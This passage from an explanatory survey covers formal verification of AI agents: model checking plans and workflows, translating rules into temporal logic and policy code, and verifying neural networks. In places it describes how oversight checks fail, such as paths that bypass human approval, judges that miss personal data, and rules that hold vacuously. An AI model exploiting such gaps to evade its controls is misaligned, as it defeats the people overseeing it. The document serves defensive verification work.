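Checking one given plan is much easier. If the starting state is known and each action has a predictable result, a program can step through the plan and test each precondition. A plan written by a language model can therefore be quick to check even if it was hard to find. The hardness results apply to questions about every sequence of actions an agent might take.

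Planning is harder still when actions have uncertain results and the agent cannot see the whole state. The payment assistant, for instance, sees the transfer tool's replies but not the bank's ledger. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether any plan has a chance of success above a given threshold if plans may have any length. The agent has only a probability for each possible state. Even with two states, these probabilities can take infinitely many values, so a search through them may never end.

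This result is narrow in scope. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable, because only finitely many plans remain. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, if the agent fully observes the state and the problem lists all states explicitly, it takes polynomial time to decide whether a good enough policy (a rule that chooses each action from what the agent has observed) exists. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) notes that even under partial observation, an algorithm can decide whether some policy can reach a goal state, when the question involves no threshold.

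### The Remote Agent

NASA developed the Remote Agent software to control a spacecraft without detailed commands from the ground. One component wrote plans, the Executive carried them out, and a third component diagnosed faults. In May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the probe Deep Space 1. This was the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight.

Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had used SPIN to check part of the Executive. Their results concern only the software that carried out plans, because they did not model the planner. The Executive ran several tasks at once, and these could conflict, for example if one needed a camera on and another tried to turn it off. To prevent this, a task had to lock any condition it depended on. A background process slept until something changed, then checked whether any locked condition had failed.

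The team reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to a 500-line model of the locks, with a small number of tasks and conditions. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks. Each SPIN search took at most 20 seconds and typically covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

They checked two properties. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must stop. The search led them to five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and one only wasted time. All four violations arose when processes interleaved in ways the programmers had not expected.

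In one of them, the background process checked for changes, found none, and went to sleep. If a change occurred between the check and the sleep, the process missed the signal and stayed asleep through the failure. The payment assistant had the same kind of flaw, since its check was also out of date when it acted. The team suggested the same kind of repair, making the test and the wait a single uninterruptible step.

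The model was an informal simplification, and nobody proved that it preserved all the errors in the real code, so some may have gone unnoticed. But every error the team found in the model was also in the code, and the developers thought they would probably have missed them otherwise.

Less than a day after the Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft, the Executive stopped working. Two of its processes were deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was a gap between a test and a wait, the same pattern that SPIN had found in 1997, but in a part of the Executive written after that check. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not triggered the deadlock, because it depended on unlikely timing. The flight team found the cause the same day and completed the remaining objectives later that week.

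Havelund and colleagues then tried to find the error without being told where it was. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and others modelled these over a weekend. The model checker found the deadlock. The result is weaker evidence than finding an unknown error, since they knew roughly what kind of failure had occurred and recognised the pattern from 1997. But it shows that the method could have caught the error before launch if someone had applied it to the new code.

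### Agents with explicit beliefs

Later work checked the decisions themselves. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) studied belief-desire-intention agents, which store their beliefs about the world, their long-term goals (desires) and the goals they are currently pursuing (intentions) as explicit data. They act by choosing from plans that a programmer has written. In a robot or aircraft, a separate control system handles continuous tasks such as steering.

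Because beliefs and intentions are data, a specification can refer to them. In the formulas that Dennis and colleagues use, B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends", and ∨ means "or". One requirement for a rescue robot is:

B found_human → F (B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then eventually it either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

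Their model checker runs the agent's actual program through all its possible executions, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent. The outside world still has to be simplified. For example, a precise position becomes a yes-or-no fact such as "close enough to the target". Whenever the agent receives information, the checker tries every combination of these inputs, so the result holds whatever the sensor readings are. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations to try each time.

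In exchange, the proof covers less. The usual safety property is G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with G B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Suppose a rescue robot leaves a building because it believes every room is empty, but its sensor has missed someone under the rubble. The robot has satisfied its specification even though the person is still trapped. Similarly, if a revocation message arrives late, the payment assistant may send an email because it believes it still has access. That decision is correct given the assistant's beliefs, but sending the email breaks P3.

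The case for this approach is that nobody can model the real world completely. A proof about real outcomes can depend on assumptions hidden in the model that users never learn about. Dennis and colleagues keep such assumptions separate from the proof about the agent's choices. If engineers have good evidence that the sensor detects every trapped person, they can add this as an explicit assumption and derive a conclusion about the real building. The proof about the agent's choices remains valid even if the assumption turns out to be false.

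The method does not apply directly to language models, which have no readable list of beliefs and no fixed set of plans for a checker to examine.

### Turning a written plan into a model

One way to apply model checking to language-model agents is to have a language model write the formal model. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, using PlanBench, a set of planning problems described in English. They simplified the task to checking whether a given plan was valid.

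The language model had to translate each plan into a Kripke structure, the standard mathematical form of a state graph. A Kripke structure has a finite set of states, the possible starting states, the permitted transitions, and a label on each state listing the facts that are true there. Each fact in the problem became a true-or-false variable, and each action became an update that applied only if its preconditions held. A counter kept the actions in order. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the plan satisfied the formula F goal, which means that the plan eventually reaches the goal.

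The counter fixes the order of actions, so such a structure has little or no branching, and the checker essentially replays the plan. State explosion is therefore not a problem here, and the difficult part is the translation.

| Language model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | model checking | 34.6% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
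| GPT-5 | model checking | 6.9% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

F1 combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans that the method accepted. The scores leave out plans for which the translation failed and NuSMV gave no verdict. If these counted as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking would be about 89%.

On this task, both language models judged plans more accurately on their own than with model checking, and GPT-5 took only a third of the time. Model checking does provide a formal model that people can inspect and, when a plan fails, a counterexample. Even a positive verdict needs care, because Ramani and colleagues found that some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed without fully reflecting the original plan. NuSMV cannot detect such errors because it checks only the translation.

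### Checking a workflow's graph

Other tools avoid this translation by working with developers' existing code. Many agents run inside a workflow, a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a language model call, a tool call or a human approval, and whose edges show which steps may follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically extracts this graph from code written with four common programming frameworks.

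Agentproof first checks the structure of the graph. In one of its examples, an agent sorts incoming emails by urgency and drafts replies, but the developer forgot to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step, so those emails never get a reply. The tool finds the dead end and returns the path that leads to it, whereas a test would catch the error only if it included a normal email.

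The basic check for human oversight tests only whether the graph contains a human approval step anywhere. A stricter, optional version removes all the approval steps and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. If it is, some path bypasses approval. For the payment assistant, the stricter check could prove that every path to the transfer tool goes through a human approval step.

For rules about order, Agentproof searches the product of the graph and an automaton, as in the P3 example. This product contains pairs of a node and an automaton state, so the number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of states. The largest search in the tests covered 24 pairs. Such searches stay small because the graph leaves out data such as amounts, recipients and the text that the language model writes. Without that data, they cannot verify a rule like P2.

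Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. It found that five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. Because they included faults on purpose, these results show that the tool can detect such faults but don't measure how common they are in practice. In one workflow, the product search found a missing review step that ten random runs did not reveal.

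The search is sound for the extracted graph, but it treats every branch as possible, including ones the program would never take, so it can raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The proof also assumes that the extracted graph is correct. In one framework, the tool identifies human approval steps by looking for "human" in a step's name, so a step called *humanize_text* could be mistaken for an approval step.

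The rules can be weaker than they look. A rule of the form "a, then eventually b" counts as broken only if a happens again before b. One sample policy, meant to ensure that software deployments are approved, requires a deployment to be followed by an approval. An agent would satisfy it by deploying once and finishing without any approval, or by getting approval only after deploying.

### Proofs about what each step needs

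A graph shows which step comes next, but not whether that step will have the information it needs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lean, a language for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check. It attaches preconditions and postconditions to every step of a workflow. For example, a step that emails a confirmation might require a supplier's address and the amount paid, so an earlier step must provide them. Lean checks that each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps establish.

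The proof assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the step's postconditions. This assumption is called LLMExec. The proof shows that the workflow as specified has no gaps, but not that a run will succeed, because the model may not produce such a result even when it can.

The conditions also come from a language model, which derives them from the written instructions for each step before the formal proof begins. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, or about 2.5%. Correcting them did not change whether any of the 12 workflows passed.

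To test whether workflows that pass the Lean checks perform better, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five other language models. On 50 hard software repair tasks, the passing workflows succeeded 58.3% of the time and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each group had only three workflows, so differences that Lean doesn't check could explain part of the gap.

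A repair experiment gives more direct evidence. One of the failing software workflows ran each step without the conversation history, so later steps lacked what earlier ones had found. Giving the steps access to the history made the workflow pass, and its success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. Such flaws are easy to overlook. When GPT-5.5 rated the software workflows against similar requirements, it gave two of the three passing workflows lower scores than all three failing ones.

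Even the workflows that passed the check failed on more than 40% of the software tasks, so the language models often did not do what the workflow required. After a run, Lean4Agent can compare the trace with the conditions to find the step that went wrong. It checks most conditions with Lean or ordinary programs and uses a language model to judge the rest, about one in nine.

### When the agent chooses or changes its own plan

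For all of these methods, someone must specify beforehand which steps can follow which. A model checker needs a finite number of states so that its search can end. Lean proofs can cover infinite sets, but they still require a written workflow.

An agent that chooses every action freely also has a graph, with one node for the language model and an edge to each tool and back. The graph is tiny but allows any action at any time. P3 fails after two events, when the user revokes access and the agent then sends an email. The agent might never do this in practice, but the graph allows it.

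A more precise model would have to predict what the language model chooses, which depends on all the text in its prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Developers can avoid having to predict these choices by restricting the agent to a fixed workflow or adding a gate that blocks the forbidden paths.

Replanning creates a similar problem. If an agent replaces its plan halfway through a task, a proof about the old plan no longer covers the remaining steps. A checker can examine the new plan before the agent continues, but it has to start from the current running totals and, for P3, from *revoked* if the user has already revoked access. Suppose the old plan sent $300 to a printing company and the new plan sends it another $300. Each plan respects a daily cap of $500, but together they exceed it.

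Checking every new plan in this way can ensure that no plan breaks a safety property, but it doesn't ensure that the agent ever finishes. An agent could keep replacing its plan just before the last step. Ruling this out takes a separate liveness proof that covers all the plans together.

A new plan may also start from a situation with no good options, as when the user revokes access after a transfer but before its confirmation. Checking one plan at a time reveals this conflict only after the assistant has paid someone, while checking every possible path would have revealed it beforehand.

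If the agent replans because a tool returned something the environment model rules out, someone has to correct the model before anyone can rely on a new proof.

Workflows that change while they run have the same weakness. Agentproof's guarantees lapse if a framework adds steps during a run, unless the tool checks the new graph. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) call for new techniques to verify planners that work out their actions as they go. They also want autonomous systems to recognise when a change has weakened or invalidated the original verification, and to warn their users. A more ambitious system might repeat the verification itself, but the part that does this would also need verifying.

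## Turning instructions into formal rules and models

A model checker needs a formal rule and a formal model, but people write their instructions in ordinary language. Increasingly, a language model translates between the two. If the translation is wrong, the checker can correctly prove the formula it received, and people then rely on a guarantee they don't have. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

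### One rule, two formulas

P3 tells the assistant to send nothing further once the user revokes access. Even if "send" covers only emails, the sentence leaves open what happens when the user later restores access. It has at least two plausible translations:

- Permanent ban: G (revoke → G ¬email)
- Ban until restored: G (revoke → (¬email W restore))

The symbol W means "weak until". The formula p W q requires p to be true at every step before q first becomes true, or forever if q never does.

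| Step | Event | Permanent ban | Ban until restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user revokes access | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |
| 2 | user restores access | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |
| 3 | assistant sends an email | violated | satisfied so far |

A user who switches the assistant off for a holiday probably wants the ban to end afterwards. If a gate enforces a permanent ban instead, the user will soon notice that no emails go out. The opposite mistake is harder to spot. If the user wanted a permanent ban but the formula encodes a temporary one, a colleague could turn access back on by accident, and the assistant would send emails without violating the formula or triggering an alarm.

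### Planetarium

The best-known measurements of translation errors come from planning, where a program can decide whether two translations mean the same thing. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 planning problems, each with an English description and a version in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning. In PDDL, a domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The benchmark supplies the domain file, so the language model writes only the problem file. The problems come from three simple worlds, where robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

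The same goal can be written correctly in many ways, so comparing two problem files word by word would not work. In a world of three blocks, if A must be on B and B on C, then C must be on the table, and a file may state this or leave it out. The program by Zuo and colleagues therefore adds to each goal every fact that holds in all the goal states the robot can reach. It then turns each problem into a graph that links facts to the objects they involve, and looks for a one-to-one renaming of objects that makes the two graphs identical. The team proved that this test accepts two files exactly when the problems are equivalent. If a description asks only for "a tower of height 3", the test accepts any choice of blocks.

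In a 2024 benchmark that tested translating text into PDDL, a formal planning language, 96.1% of the files GPT-4o wrote were valid and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the problem in the text. Nearly three-quarters of the solvable files therefore described the wrong problem, and a provably correct plan for one of them would solve the wrong task. The best model the researchers trained on the benchmark's own examples described the right problem in 34.2% of cases.

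Some of these were formatting errors. Models often added object types that the domain file did not use, and scores rose considerably when the test ignored types. The benchmark was also faulty. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that half of the 6,172 floor-tile descriptions gave the robot's name instead of its position and reversed the layout of the tiles. Programs had generated the descriptions and scored the answers, so nobody needed to read them. If the 2024 tests used the same descriptions, no model could have scored much above 80%, but that limit is far from enough to explain a score of 24.8%.

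The strongest current models make few errors on this benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 60 of its problems. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 97% right, GPT-5.5 got 93%, and the small model GPT-4.1-mini got 18%. Vaccarino and colleagues used a sample of 300 problems, of which 242 had sound descriptions, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 239 of those 242. In their review, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck and cite the 2024 scores as evidence, but those scores no longer describe the best models.

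Planetarium is easier than most real translation. Its descriptions come from templates filled in from the correct answer, so all but the deliberately faulty descriptions contain everything the formal version needs. The model also receives the domain file, which defines the actions' preconditions and effects. *PDDLCoder* (2026) sets a harder task because the model must work those out too.

Results on other material vary. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally, and each model translated more than 92% of them correctly. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and things the domain file could not express. Vaccarino and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6's first drafts gave the right answer only 40% of the time on one set of constraint and optimisation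 problems and 62% on another.

### Translating rules into temporal logic

Rules for agents often specify the order in which things must happen, and there is less evidence on how well models translate these. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, then judged all 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Newer models may do better.

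The hardest requirement, with a score of 17% across all models, was a short one that allows manual override except under two conditions. GPT-5 mini's formula amounted to "if neither condition holds, override is allowed". This does not restrict override when one of the conditions does hold, so a system that always allows override satisfies it. The same mistake would turn P3 into "if the user has not revoked access, emails are allowed", which no email could violate.

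Another requirement let the person who started a call talk, while everyone else could only listen. Models often translated just one half of this, and only 27% of attempts were right. Leaving out part of the requirement was the most common error across the study.

Models also used poor basic statements. Some used separate statements for successful and unsuccessful connections instead of one statement and its negation. The two statements are logically unrelated, so both can be true at once. If the payment assistant had separate statements *access_on* and *access_off*, a rule that bans emails when *access_on* is false would not apply after a revocation that the program recorded only under *access_off*.

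Planetarium's test has no simple equivalent here because each translation can introduce its own statements. One formula may use *email* where another uses *message_sent*, and matching them requires knowing what they mean. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a language model to compare the formulas and experts to audit its verdicts.

### Asking the user

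When a sentence has several readings, the user can choose between them without knowing any temporal logic. A program can generate several formulas, search for a trace that satisfies one but not another, and ask the user about that trace. For P3, it would ask whether the assistant may email again after the user restores access.

Newcomb and Ochoa describe another interactive tool, NL2Spec, which shows the phrase of the requirement that produced each part of the formula, so the user can correct one part at a time. Dantas and colleagues report that interactive clarification raised the share of correct translations from 44.4% to 86.1% in one case.

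Comparing drafts helps only if the drafts differ in meaning. Vaccarino and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 translate 500 logic problems three times each. About 23% of the translations gave the wrong answer, but the three results disagreed on only 7 problems, so the model mostly repeated its mistakes. If all drafts of P3 cover emails and omit money, no trace separates the drafts and the user never gets a question about money.

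### Generators and critics

Another remedy is to have one program write the rules and others criticise them until they pass. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) did this for MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that read and update medical records. The English policy has 88 rules and came from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which also supplied handwritten checks for 23 of them.

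Gemini 3 Pro translated the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar's tools then checked for syntax errors, references to things that do not exist, conflicts between rules, and rules that can never apply. Gemini 3 Pro had up to three more attempts to fix any problems they found. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the rules with the English text.

Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules and extra rules taken from the benchmark's tool code. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs, even though those runs already had the handwritten checks. The researchers attribute this to the rules covering more of the policy, but rules that are too strict would also block more runs. The rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. Many of these blocks may be right, since the policy requires the user's confirmation before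 any change. But the study did not test whether agents could still do their work under the rules.

Comments in the published rules record some departures from the policy. An earlier version blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for urgency. The policy requires the agent to ask whether a repeated entry is intended, but the Cedar rule forbids repeats because the system has no record of the user's answer.

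A language model can be a poor critic. When Vaccarino and colleagues had models review and rewrite their own translations, the rewriting introduced errors into 11.8% of the correct ones. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13.

Vaccarino and colleagues' DRAGO system uses fixed checks instead. For planning problems, it compares the number of objects in the text with the number in the file and tests whether the goal can be reached. A language model then tries to repair the fault, and DRAGO keeps the new version only if the checks find less wrong with it. This process made 1.3% of correct translations incorrect but raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points over first drafts.

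### Testing a rule on example traces

Engineers can also write short traces, decide which ones should count as violations, and check the formula against them. For P3, a trace with an email after revocation should count as a violation, and a trace with an email only before revocation should not. The formula that no email can violate would wrongly accept the first trace. A third trace, with an email after access is restored, would show which of the two readings of P3 a formula expresses.

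Such tests find an error only if one of the chosen traces triggers it. If none of the traces contains a transfer after revocation, the tests cannot show that the rule fails to cover money.

### Conflicts and rules that never apply

Rules contradict each other outright if no trace satisfies all of them. A program can search for a trace that does, but finding one is weak evidence that the rules never conflict. For example, a trace in which the user never revokes access can satisfy P3 along with rules to pay every invoice and confirm each payment by email. But these rules conflict if the user revokes access between a payment and its confirmation, as the model of the payment program showed.

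A stronger check, called realizability, tests whether the system can follow all the rules whatever the user does. Here it cannot, so this check would find the problem before anyone deployed the assistant. Newcomb and Ochoa describe FRET, a tool that supports such checks for requirements written in a restricted form of English.

A rule can also hold vacuously, only because its condition never occurs. Suppose the program sets *personal* by looking for a label on each document, but no tool ever attaches the label. P1 then holds on every trace, no matter what the assistant emails or to whom. A checker can detect this by searching the model for a run in which *email* and *personal* are both true and finding none.

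Even a rule that passes this check may never apply in practice. Several of the Cedar rules, including one that limits each session to a single patient, need a record of earlier steps. These rules are not vacuous, because such a record can exist, but they never block anything if the surrounding program doesn't supply it.

Many wrong formulas pass all these checks. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose formulas were grammatical, satisfiable and non-trivial 86.2% of the time but had the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong.

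### When a requirement is missing

Suppose a printing company sends the same $200 invoice twice, and the assistant pays both copies. The user wanted to pay each invoice once but never wrote that down. The $400 total is under the $500 daily cap, so P2 holds, and the other two rules do not concern payments.

| Check | Result for P1, P2 and P3 |
|---|---|
| Questions to the user | no reading of any rule concerns duplicate invoices |
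| Critic | the formulas match the written instructions |
| Example traces | all pass, unless someone thought of including a duplicate |
| Conflict check | the assistant can keep all three rules |
| Vacuity check | every rule can apply |

Omissions are easier to find when the written instructions state a requirement that the translation drops. Mondl and colleagues label each Cedar rule with its source, so a reviewer can list the policy clauses that have no rule. Without such a list, omissions can be hard to notice. Vaccarino and colleagues describe them as DRAGO's main blind spot, because a translation with a missing constraint usually runs without any sign of error.

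If the gap is in the instructions themselves, people have to look beyond the text to find it. The MedAgentBench policy drew on a hazard analysis, which starts from the losses to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. For the payment assistant, such an analysis might well identify duplicate payments as a hazard, but it cannot show that the list of hazards is complete.

### Words that resist definition

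To formalise P1, someone has to define *personal*. A program can search an email for phone numbers, but personal data takes many other forms. "The accountant who was off sick in March" identifies someone only to colleagues. Two emails that are harmless separately can together reveal who a patient is. "Harm" is even harder to define, because it depends on what happens after the action and on whose interests count. For example, stopping a payment might prevent a fraud or ruin a small supplier.

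The Cedar translation shows that such terms tend to be dropped or replaced. Mondl and colleagues left out five of the policy's privacy rules, including one against helping to re-identify patients, because they found no condition on a tool call that would express them. They replaced others with conditions a program can check. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once, so an agent may still fetch 40 records it does not need. The policy also allows the use of patient information only for patient care. The Cedar rule checks that the tool call gives "patient care" as its purpose, but the agent fills in that purpose itself. A proof about these substitutes can be exact without proving that the agent follows the original rules.

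The alternative is to let a judge decide. P1 then becomes:

G ((email ∧ flagged) → approved)

Here *flagged* is true when the judge reports personal data. The original P1 follows from this formula only if the judge never misses any:

G ((email ∧ personal) → flagged)

People can measure how often this assumption fails. Suppose a judge catches 99% of emails with personal data, and the assistant tries to send 1,000 of them to unapproved recipients. On average, 10 get through. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 1,000 is about 0.004%.

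The claim has changed from "never" to an estimated rate. The estimate applies only to emails like those in the test, and it may not hold against someone who looks for wording the judge misses. The rule's meaning can also change while the formula stays the same, for instance when a company updates the model behind the judge.

Some rules can avoid the judge altogether. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* argues that simple symbolic checks can enforce many of the requirements that developers now leave to a model's judgement. For P1, a gate could block every email to an unapproved recipient, whatever the email contains:

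G (email → approved)

Any trace that satisfies this formula also satisfies P1, under any definition of personal data. But the assistant cannot send even a harmless email to a new supplier until someone adds the supplier to the list.

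## Verifying the neural network that chooses the actions

The methods described so far assume that the language model might output anything. But a language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose weights its developer knows, so in principle one could prove properties of the function itself. Researchers can do this for small networks, but they have proved only narrow results for language models.

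### What a network verifier proves

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

A verifier proves the claim, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or gives up.

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, which score the advice options. The network's advice is the option with the lowest score. One property requires that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never outputs "no conflict". For this property, X specifies a range for each input, and the proof covers the infinitely many situations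 within those ranges.

Another common property is local robustness. X contains every image that differs from a given photo by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y requires the label to stay the same.

### Where the bounds become loose

Most verifiers push the whole set X through the network one layer at a time. The simplest method, interval bounds, keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron.

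Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = 2a + 2b − 1

Both a and b range from 0 to 1, so the interval method bounds y between −1 and 3. But y never exceeds 1, because a and b cannot both be positive. The interval method cannot account for this because it tracks each neuron separately. The property y ≤ 2 therefore holds, but interval bounds cannot prove it.

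The error grows with depth. Stacking more copies of the same layer leaves the true range between −1 and 1, but the interval method's upper bound rises to 7 after two layers, 15 after three, and 2,047 after ten.

Better methods track how neurons depend on the input. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. In larger networks such linear bounds become loose too, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. Here, if x is at least 0, then b = 0 and y = 2a − 1, which is at most 1. The case x < 0 works the same way.

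*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combined linear bounds with splitting. Methods that track more dependencies give tighter bounds but need more computation, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

Splitting can take a very long time. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once a verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function that is easy to check. But the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as in state explosion in model checking. Verifiers succeed when tight bounds rule out most cases at once.

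### The worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. A VNN-COMP benchmark called SAT ReLU does this with puzzles that ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, such as "p or q or not r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. One neuron is enough to test this condition:

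max(0, r − p − q)

For inputs of 0 and 1, the result is 1 if r is true and p and q are false, which is the only way to break the condition, and 0 otherwise. Other neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network produce a certain output. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

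This result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

Language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text of varying length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer that accepts or rejects texts, whether there is any text it accepts. Checking whether some text triggers a forbidden output is the same problem. The proof applies to idealised transformers, which can process texts of any length and calculate without a fixed limit on precision.

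Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits and read a limited amount of text. As with planning, limiting the length makes the problem decidable. So does fixed precision, at least for transformers whose encoding of word position is periodic. But Sälzer and colleagues also proved that the problem can be NEXPTIME-hard with fixed precision. This rules out any polynomial-time algorithm, so the obstacle for real language models is the time verification takes.

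In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain why a verifier that can only query the model needs so much computation. In the worst case it has to try every text in the set, because any text it skips could be the violation. They propose approximating the transformer with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with a number on each transition, which is easier to analyse. Their construction covers transformers with one layer and requires the model's output for every pair of text fragments up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and fragments of up to two tokens, there are about 10^20 pairs.

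### The networks that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP 2026 tested 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the programming agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
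| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the scores are acceptable in a given range of situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range leaves the label the same |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | small pixel changes leave the label the same |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to selected pixels, from one to all of them, leave the label the same |

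The high scores are partly due to the choice of problems. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, uses models cut down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and these models label only about 60% of test images correctly.

VGG16 has more parameters than the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, which has 124 million, so size is not the only obstacle. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds fit such products poorly. Still, Mistral 7B, a small language model by current standards, has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify memory as a practical limit, because standard verifiers keep all their matrices on one graphics processor. They adapted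 two methods used to train large models to spread this work over several processors.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then make more mistakes. One image classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove for 66.0% of the images that the label stays correct under any pixel changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labels only 57.2% correctly, and the provable share is 35.5%.

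Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even a correct tool may treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the computer that runs the network rounds numbers. The verdict can therefore be unreliable when an output is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof that another program can check.

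### Networks that act repeatedly

Most of these problems concern a single output, but an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Closed-loop verification accounts for this in networks that control physical systems. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and computes a set containing every action the network could choose. It then uses the system's equations of motion to compute a set containing every possible next state, and repeats the process. If none of the state sets overlaps the forbidden region, the system is safe for the steps computed.

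*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. The car in front suddenly brakes, and the verifier has to prove that the network keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The network acts every 0.1 seconds, so the proof covers 50 decisions. Another problem covers 20 decisions, made one second apart.

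A proof of this kind comes closest to a proof about an agent's whole run, but it is hard to extend to longer runs because the overestimate compounds with each step. If each step made the computed set an extra 10% too wide, the set would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps. The method also needs equations for everything outside the network, which engineers have for a car but nobody has for how suppliers reply to emails.

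### Small distances between texts

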